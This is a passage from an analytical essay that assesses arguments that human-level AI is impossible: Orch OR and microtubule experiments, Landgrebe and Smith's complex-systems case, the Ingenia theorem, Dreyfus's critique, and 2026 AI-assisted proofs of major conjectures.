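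Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had tested the wrong theory. In Orch OR, they argued, each atomic nucleus need only be in two places about one nuclear diameter apart. That distance is a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), about ten million times less than Tegmark assumed. They also replaced the large charge with the weaker pull of tubulin, a molecule with a positive and a negative end. These changes raised the estimate to between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. They then proposed that ordered water and a protein gel around the microtubules could extend it much further.

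| | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Tegmark's estimate | 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| Hagan and colleagues' corrected estimate | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Their estimate with ordered water and gel | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> |
| Needed for the original Orch OR | 2.5 × 10<sup>−2</sup> |
| Needed for the faster version | 10<sup>−7</sup> |

Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, which seems backwards. *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake in their treatment of temperature.

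Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark's kink is not part of Orch OR, but their main correction, a separation of about a femtometre, causes a problem for the theory. A femtometre is about a hundred-thousandth of the width of an atom. Two versions of a protein that differ by so little would behave almost identically in a cell, so it is hard to see how a choice between them could affect a synapse. Hagan and colleagues themselves describe tubulin's change of shape as a movement of about a tenth of the radius of half a tubulin molecule, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. Their decoherence time is inversely proportional to the separation, so with 0.2 nanometres it would fall to about a nanosecond or less. That is too short even for the faster version of Orch OR unless the proposed shielding works extremely well.

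Tegmark added that even a well-protected quantum state would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. Supporters of Orch OR can answer that the microtubules communicate with the rest of the neuron only before and after each superposition, and Hagan and colleagues agree that a neuron is never in a superposition of firing and not firing. But Orch OR still requires the superposition to extend across thousands of separate neurons, with fluid and moving ions between them. Penrose called it an "extraordinary challenge" to see how this could happen, though he maintained that it must happen somehow. His confidence depends on the Gödel argument, because nothing known about neurons suggests that such a superposition occurs.

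These are all calculations. In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, Echternach (2026) thinks that microtubules may well support quantum effects, but calls for researchers to measure decoherence times in them directly before discussing any role in the brain. *What is quantum biology?* leaves open whether relevant quantum effects exist in living things over distances much greater than a few nanometres.

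### Rats, microtubules and anaesthetic gas

Hameroff sees anaesthetics as a clue because they remove consciousness while leaving many other brain functions intact. The better an anaesthetic gas dissolves in oil, the stronger it tends to be, which suggests that it acts in oily pockets inside proteins. Tubulin has such pockets, and anaesthetic gases bind to it. According to Orch OR, the gases cause unconsciousness by damping quantum oscillations there. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* supports this by pointing out that no receptor or combination of receptors has fully explained how anaesthetics work. But other proteins have oily pockets too, and anaesthetics may act on several of them.

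If anaesthetics act on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay their effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this with eight male rats. They put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, and turned the rat on its back. A rat counted as unconscious when it failed to get all four paws back on the ground within 30 seconds. After an injection of epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to reach this point, with a delay in seven of the eight. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

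The main weakness is that each rat's sessions without the drug all came first, so the rats might have been getting used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues' most cautious estimate was that this could explain about 40 of the 69 seconds, although some of their measurements suggested no such effect. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, but over about 70 days, while the sessions after the drug lasted at most 22 days. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying measurements, the effect was still statistically significant, but the likely range fell from 37–109 seconds to 13–43. A group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have been a much better comparison.

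Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study by Na Li and colleagues broadly replicated the effect in mice with different microtubule drugs, which makes it more likely that microtubules are involved in how isoflurane works. Neither study is good evidence for quantum effects. Microtubules transport supplies that synapses need, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons respond to anaesthetic without any quantum effects. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be consistent with conventional theories, but argue that Orch OR's prediction was riskier because it specified that microtubules would matter. This is a fair point, but it only weakly supports Orch OR because the prediction doesn't require the quantum part of the theory.

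Isoflurane also acts on the type 1 ryanodine receptor. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice with an altered receptor that the gas cannot activate were resistant to it. None of these experiments bears on noncomputability, because a drug could delay unconsciousness by a minute whether or not a computer can simulate the brain.

### Ultraviolet light in tubulin networks

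Other experiments look for quantum effects in microtubules outside the brain. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Tryptophans close together can share the absorbed energy and release it faster than any of them could alone, a quantum effect called *superradiance*. Faster release leaves less time for the energy to turn into heat, so superradiance should increase the share of absorbed light that the tryptophans re-emit.

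Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, measured this share in solutions at two wavelengths:

| Sample | 280 nanometres | 295 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Separate tubulin molecules | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Microtubules | 17.6% | 14.7% |

The increase from tubulin to microtubules is what superradiance would produce, but microtubules scatter light, so the figures for them are averages of high and low estimates (19.5% and 15.7% at 280 nanometres). Babcock and colleagues did not measure how quickly the light comes out, which would be a more direct test. They studied larger structures, with more than 100,000 tryptophans, only in simulations. In a simulated centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules found in many cells, the fastest state released light about 3,600 times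 as fast as a single tryptophan. Adding disorder comparable to the effect of room temperature reduced the speed-up to about 20 times. Echternach notes that two reviews from 2026 still describe it as an open question whether the measurements in microtubules need a quantum explanation at all.

Even if they do, this is probably not the effect that Orch OR needs. Light absorbed by tryptophan moves hardly any mass, while objective reduction requires mass to be in two places at once. Penrose made a similar point in 1996 about an earlier theory of superradiance in microtubules. He said the process was necessarily a quantum effect but, as it stood, not the kind his arguments required.

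The measured distances are short too. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an earlier experiment in which absorbed energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, less than the length of one tubulin molecule. Two anaesthetics reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. The theory predicts some reduction, but a change of about one nanometre in a test tube is far smaller in scale than the collapse it proposes, of a superposition spread over thousands of neurons.

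These results don't support noncomputability and are, if anything, slight evidence against it. Babcock and colleagues predicted superradiance by simulating tryptophan networks on ordinary computers. Echternach also describes experiments on *Euplotes*, a single-celled creature that walks using a network of microtubule fibres. A drug that stabilises microtubules improved its coordination, and one that breaks them up abolished it. Microtubules may well help process information in that cell, but the researchers compared its gait to a finite-state machine, which is much simpler than a Turing machine.

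### Whether quantum events would explain experience

Chalmers raised an objection that would apply even if every experiment had supported Orch OR. He asked why quantum events in microtubules should give rise to experience, and thought this was as hard to answer as the same question about ordinary neurons or computation. He suspected that quantum theories of consciousness are attractive partly because consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, and people hope the two mysteries have a common source.

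Ma and Wang object more specifically that Orch OR does not explain which collapses correspond to seeing red, or why. It is also unclear why 40 collapses a second would feel like a continuous stream and not a flicker. Some supporters answer that the basic ingredients of experience are already present in the geometry of space-time, and that each collapse gives the brain access to them. This assumes a link between physics and experience without explaining it. Someone who thinks computation produces consciousness could likewise assume a basic link between computation and experience, without any new physics.

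Penrose conceded that the right theory of physics would not solve the mystery of the mind without help from psychology and biology. But he hoped the new theory would be so unlike present physics that consciousness might fit naturally into it. Because the theory doesn't exist, nobody can rule out that possibility, but it can't be used as evidence for Orch OR either.

Penrose argues only against computers, so a device that used the same physical action as the brain could in principle be conscious. A standard quantum computer would not qualify, because it computes only what a Turing machine can. To design such a device, engineers would first need the theory of collapse that Penrose thinks is missing.

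## Arguments that intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

One recent argument against human-level AI is that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of a mind, so nobody can write a program that works like a mind. Another is that no method can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time. Neither argument depends on Gödel's theorem or undiscovered physics.

### Minds as complex systems

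Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate and defend the first argument, which comes from their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. In outline, they argue:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
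3. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model that captures all the behaviour of a complex system.
4. So no computer can be as intelligent as a person.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. The weather and the stock market are complex, but a microchip with billions of transistors is only complicated, because it follows the fixed rules its engineers designed. In a review of the book, the philosopher Simon (2023) lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. For example, their parts come and go, they run on a steady supply of energy, and small differences in them can grow into large ones. The central feature in the 2026 paper is that these systems are *non-ergodic*.

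### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a million people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

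Suppose an enormous number of people each start with $100. After 100 rounds their average wealth is about $13,000, but the median player has 52 cents. Only about 14% have more than they started with, and a few very lucky players hold most of the money.

Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning cannot capture human behaviour and its surroundings because both are non-ergodic. There is a theoretical guarantee that a program which does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones, but only if both sets of examples come from the same probability distribution. They argue that human life doesn't keep to one distribution, so success in training doesn't guarantee success on new examples.

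The gamble does little to support this conclusion, because a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it does not generalise to real complex systems, which have no such simple rule. So if those systems are impossible to model, the reason must be something other than non-ergodicity.

A process can be non-ergodic even if its distribution never changes. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a bag with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, then tosses it forever. Across many coins, half of all tosses come up heads, but any one coin gives only heads or only tails, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after seeing the first toss, anyone can predict the rest, and a program trained on a few coins from the bag would learn to do the same.

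Landgrebe and Smith are still right that the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, but they need to show that machines must then do worse than people.

### Equations and starting conditions that nobody can get

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they agree that the brain is a physical system, but they make three replies to the argument that a computer could therefore simulate it. First, they say that Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical object is only a conjecture about physics. Second, they argue that nobody could obtain the equations a simulation requires, or the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them. Third, they point out that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one possible course of events, and would not predict the world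 in which that brain has to act.

The reply about starting conditions is a good objection to copying a particular person atom by atom. But an intelligent machine does not have to copy anyone, just as, in Simon's example, a model can behave as hurricanes generally do without predicting when a particular one will reach land. The reply about predicting the world would also rule out human intelligence, since a person's life is also a single course of events and people cannot predict the world either.

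These replies also weaken the conclusion, because Landgrebe and Smith accept that a simulation might be possible in principle and argue only that the models it needs are unobtainable in practice. Yet they still call human-level AI mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023) objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they have not proved this. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable supposes that a program solves it and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead examine the known kinds of mathematical model and argue that none is good enough, which leaves open the possibility that someone will invent a better one.

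According to Rapaport, their book answers that this would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and says that physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that early humans couldn't have imagined calculus either. Two physicists' expectations are weak evidence about all future mathematics.

Rapaport also accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding a perfect model when a partial one might do. They have denied this, and say that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem while looking for food. That may be true, but a machine could solve the same problem differently.

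### Whether people cope any better with the unexpected

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation. They think brains can do this and programs cannot, because a program depends on past data.

But the past also shaped people's brains, through natural selection in their ancestors' surroundings and through their own experience. A person who moves to a foreign city or loses her sight has no guarantee that her habits will still work, yet people often manage. So a system can cope with new conditions without a guarantee that it will.

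Landgrebe and Smith can answer that brains cope by some means other than a mathematical model. That may be true, but they would then have to explain why no program could do as well by its own means. A change in conditions does not explain this, because it affects people and programs alike.

People's ability to cope is also limited. Simon asks whether individuals really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and notes that computer models, although imperfect, are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. If coping requires only rough models like these, a machine could have them too, and if it requires more, people do not cope either. Rapaport makes the same point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want these cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not nearly that reliable, so a car could match them without meeting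 that standard.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that nobody can say whether a system is "general" without specifying a range of tasks, how often each comes up, and what resources the system may use. A small change in the mix of tasks can mean that a general system no longer counts as general. But the same applies to people, who converse easily because they grew up among speakers and fail at large calculations that are easy for a machine.

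Landgrebe and Smith might retreat to the claim that a machine must itself be a complex system to be intelligent. Simon sees no clear reason why a digital system couldn't be one. During training, for example, an artificial neural network changes constantly and can get stuck in one region of its possible settings, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program whose output resembles a complex system's is still not a complex system. Even if they are right, they still have to show that intelligence requires this kind of complexity.

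### Their case against benchmarks

Many people answer Landgrebe and Smith by pointing to AI systems' rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because the problems had been in their training data.

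SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the scores differ partly because the newer tasks are longer and harder. They also report that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result.

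These are real problems, but they do not all inflate scores. A model scores too high if it has memorised the answers and too low if the test is faulty. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that a bad test of an ability is not evidence that the ability is missing. They make a testable prediction that machines will fail on new and constantly changing problems unlike anything in their training data. Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of this because their solutions could not have been in the training data.

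Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument about the *universal approximation theorem*, which supporters of neural networks often cite. Under this theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. But this only means that suitable connection strengths exist, and training might never find them.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation and that human-level AI is possible in principle. They argue, however, that learning human-level AI from data is intractable, so nobody will manage it in practice.

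"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She wants a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves at least slightly like a person.

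"Slightly" has an exact meaning. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Then program *A* is good enough if

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 3 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, the fraction is 3%, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to do a little better than that. The margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as *n*, the length of a situation's description, increases, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method can sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

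Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem. It states that this problem is intractable if, as is widely assumed, NP-complete problems cannot be solved quickly, even using random numbers.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of digits with a single 0 or 1. She knows that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts the final digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. She has to find out which. This sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The proof of the Ingenia theorem then runs as follows:

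1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a quick method that solves her problem.
2. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and the final digit as what a person did.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that beats chance. If not, nothing it finds can noticeably beat chance.
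5. The best program's score therefore reveals which is true, so the method solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
6. Hirahara proved that this is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like in casual use but must go wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that learning one ability at a time would not help, because a quick way to learn and combine all the parts would be a quick method for the whole, which they argue is impossible.

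### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap in the second step of the proof. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies her method to examples that have nothing to do with people and can follow any distribution a computer can quickly sample from. A method that learns human behaviour very well might fail on these examples, in which case step 5 does not follow.

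If Dr Ingenia's method has to work on every such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some rules that are easy to follow are hard to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. For example, anyone who has the secret key can run a good encryption program, but its output looks random to everyone else.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out learning tasks that machines can learn. The proof doesn't depend on what people are like, so it would work equally well if "what a person did" were replaced with "the correct label for a photograph". Learning to label the photographs in ImageNet would then be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, while ImageNet is a fixed collection. That answer doesn't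 apply to Guerzhoy's second example, telling whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey. The same reasoning would make this intractable, but it is easy to learn for images of any size.

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program behaves like people. A method that ignores its data and always prints that program would solve Dr Ingenia's problem for human behaviour at once. This method is useless in practice, because nobody knows which program to print, but it exists on their own assumption. The theorem can therefore only be about methods that must handle many different distributions.

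Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to him, and van Rooij and Guest have continued to describe AI systems as decoys on the basis of the theorem. Guerzhoy discusses one possible defence of the proof, that it allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. He answers that these distributions can still include much that no human would produce, such as strings of meaningless symbols.

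### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would have to start with a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to show that learning this behaviour is intractable even though the behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess make legal moves, for example, and people who speak mostly follow a grammar.

One way to try to prove that machines cannot learn human behaviour would be to look for something people do that is provably hard to learn. People can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including one that encrypts messages with a secret key, and no machine could learn to predict the results from examples. But other people couldn't predict them either, so this would not make the machine less capable than a person. Guerzhoy therefore argues that the proof would have to involve a hard-to-learn part of human behaviour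 that is interesting in its own right. He adds that learning may become easier if the examples include the written working as well as the answer.

A repaired proof would also have to allow for a learning method's built-in assumptions, which computer scientists call its *inductive bias*. The networks that first classified ImageNet's pictures well treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. No bias helps with every possible problem, but a suitable one can make a particular problem much easier. Children seem to have very good ones, since they learn to talk and behave like the people around them from a modest number of examples. Nobody has proved that engineers cannot find a bias that works as well.

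Both arguments start from a very large class of cases in which no method is certain to succeed, and wrongly conclude that every method will fail in the particular case of human intelligence. Similarly, the proofs that some neural circuits are intractable to find do not settle whether those in actual brains are. Guerzhoy gives the example of lists of true-or-false conditions like those in 3-SAT, which a computer can solve quickly when each condition involves at most two variables. To find out how hard human intelligence is to model or learn, researchers have to study its structure, or try to build it and see how far they get.

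### Ways of building a mind that the arguments do not cover

Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns machines that engineers design from a mathematical model. They agree that people create intelligence without mathematics whenever they have children. Simon mentions neural organoids, small assemblies of living brain cells that researchers can program. He argues that these can certainly be complex in the required sense, even if a digital system cannot.

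The Ingenia theorem covers programs that learn from examples of human behaviour, but not machines that learn by trial and error from their own experience or that researchers build by copying the structure of a brain. It also concerns whether a program resembles people rather than whether it matches their abilities. A program that plays chess far better than any human will often choose moves that no human would, which makes it a poor imitation of a human but not a worse player.

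In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) considers the broader claim that no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language. Physical processes on Earth did produce such beings, so if the claim is true and P ≠ NP, humans exist only because of an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good reason to doubt the claim. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, so its success does not show that engineers could do the same in a few decades.

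## Past claims about what machines cannot do, and the record so far

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on unfamiliar problems is one of many about what machines cannot do. Some of the earlier ones are more than seventy years old, so their outcomes can be checked.

One machine that does a task refutes the claim that no machine can do it, but a machine that fails shows only that nobody has built a better one yet. However, a failure that lasted for decades while machines improved at everything else would be some evidence of a real limit.

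### Turing's list

In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind or resourceful, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, learn from experience, use words properly, make mistakes or do anything really new. They also said no machine would ever fall in love, make anyone fall in love with it, or enjoy strawberries and cream.

Turing noticed that people seldom gave reasons for their claims about what machines cannot do. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose. He attributed many of the supposed limits to those machines' small memories.

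Machines have since done much of what an observer can check. Language models use words properly, and some people have fallen in love with chatbots. Models learn from experience during training, although their connection strengths usually stay fixed once people start using them. They also make mistakes, often of the kind Turing distinguished from breakdowns, in which a machine runs perfectly but reaches a false conclusion. But falling in love and enjoying strawberries are partly experiences, so no behavior could show that a machine had done either.

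Turing also forecast that by about 2000 an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questioning. He was about 25 years too early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) asked people to chat with a person and a machine for five minutes and then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and 36% otherwise. Five minutes of chat is not a demanding test, though, since participants chose ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

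### Dreyfus on skill and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus supplied the reasons that Turing had found missing. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued roughly as follows:

1. To program a skill, someone must state it as explicit facts and rules.
2. Skilled people do not work from such rules. They have know-how, which comes from having a body and from long practice.
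3. Rules can't replace know-how, because each rule needs further rules about when to apply it. People avoid this regress because they already sense what matters in a situation.
4. So no program can have the skill.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later supported the second step with an experiment. They had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he can hardly have been deliberately working through rules.

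The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave a good example of the third step in 1960. In a short story about a boy who finds his toy box, one sentence reads "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this pen is a playpen because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would let a computer work this out.

Language models now interpret such sentences routinely. Dreyfus's own record is also poor. He reported in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost to one, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack. He said he had only described the programs of the time, but he had also argued that calculating moves could not replace strong players' ability to see what matters on the board. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second. In 1972 Dreyfus had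 also listed translation and the recognition of distorted patterns among the tasks he thought programs could not handle.

Dreyfus's defenders reply that today's systems are not the kind he attacked. Translation networks learned from examples, much as Dreyfus thought people do, rather than from rules that someone wrote down and typed in. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) describes how the Go program AlphaGo uses a trained network to suggest promising moves and another part to calculate what would follow from them. The network does roughly what Dreyfus said experts do when they see a good move without working it out.

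The defenders are right, and Dreyfus deserves credit for seeing how little of a skill people can put into words. But their reply is incompatible with his conclusion about computers. A trained network runs on an ordinary digital computer, which follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Those rules are not about boxes or pens, so the first step of his argument was wrong. The Dreyfus brothers took neural networks seriously in 1988, but argued that a network would probably need a body and needs like ours to generalise as people do. Models trained largely on text have made that doubtful too, at least for language.

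### Penrose's chess positions

Penrose used chess to argue that computers calculate without understanding. In *Shadows of the Mind* he described a position in which Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but a wall of White's pawns keeps Black's pieces out. White can draw by moving the king back and forth behind the wall. Deep Thought, one of the strongest programs of its day, instead captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game.

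In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a similar puzzle. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen and two rooks, which are trapped behind pawns, and three bishops that all move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, where the bishops can't attack it. Engines scored the position as an overwhelming win for Black, but players who let the engines continue found that the engines usually moved White's king back and forth and drew.

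The puzzles show a real difference between people and those engines, which counted pieces and looked ahead a limited number of moves. A person can see that the wall will hold however long the game lasts. But chess has finitely many positions, and a short program could check that the trapped pieces can never get out. The puzzles therefore illustrate what Penrose meant by understanding, but they give no reason to think it is noncomputable.

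### How machines came to prove famous conjectures

Mathematics is a much better test of Penrose's view, and most experts expected machines to take longer to succeed at it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result on the same subject while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

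The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came that November. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude and started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced that technique with a sequence of transformations, and Claude determined how many the argument needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

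Claude's written version was more than 250,000 pages long, so on 20 November Alpöge released only the computer-checkable version, 17 million lines in the language Lean. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step in a Lean file follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages because two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

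A kernel cannot check whether the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean community compared it with the definition already in Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics. The two matched exactly. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The community certified the proof on 21 November. The files also prove a generalised form of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

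An OpenAI model did more of the work alone on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. It wrote a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model finished its argument on 9 September, the Lean version was ready on 16 October, and the company announced the result on 26 October. A committee of five outside physicists and mathematicians, led by David Gross, checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and accepted the proof on 10 November. The committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written argument.

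The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten guesses that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), criticizes the lack of proper credit for earlier human work.

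Proving that the theory exists is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open and requires showing that the theory's lightest particle has some mass. The mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the institute's rules exclude this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. He disputes how much of the prize problem the model solved, but his objection does not challenge the theorem it proved.

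Quantum computers are exponentially faster than ordinary ones at some problems with a special structure. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can almost never answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Lean also verified this proof. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that human experts had also read and understood the argument.

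Without such checks, machine proofs are less dependable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated referee found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions held after correction. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team showed that the Lean code for a solution to a problem about fluids, released by OpenAI in September, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code is still a correct solution. Machines also now do much of the work of formal checking. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude took eleven days to finish a Lean version of the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project that Kevin Buzzard had begun in 2024 with several years of funding.

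That autumn, OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which states in effect that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This affects the argument that brains are too complex to understand. Ramaswamy's claim that finding a brain circuit takes exponentially many experiments needed an assumption of this kind, so it has lost its usual support. The weaker result, that no quick method exists unless P = NP, still stands.

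### What the proofs mean for Penrose's case

Penrose held that mathematicians discover proofs through insight that no computation can supply. Even Feferman, who rejected Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, thought machines could not have the understanding needed to find proofs. The autumn's results are strong evidence against both claims, because the systems that found these proofs run on ordinary computers.

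A defender of Penrose could say that people supplied the insight. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. That reply is weaker for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which a system proved during a three-day run. The models did learn from centuries of human mathematics, which perhaps took noncomputable insight to create. But a computer's input can include a finite library. If a computation can start from what people have written and reach proofs they had failed to find, then finding those proofs does not itself require noncomputable insight.

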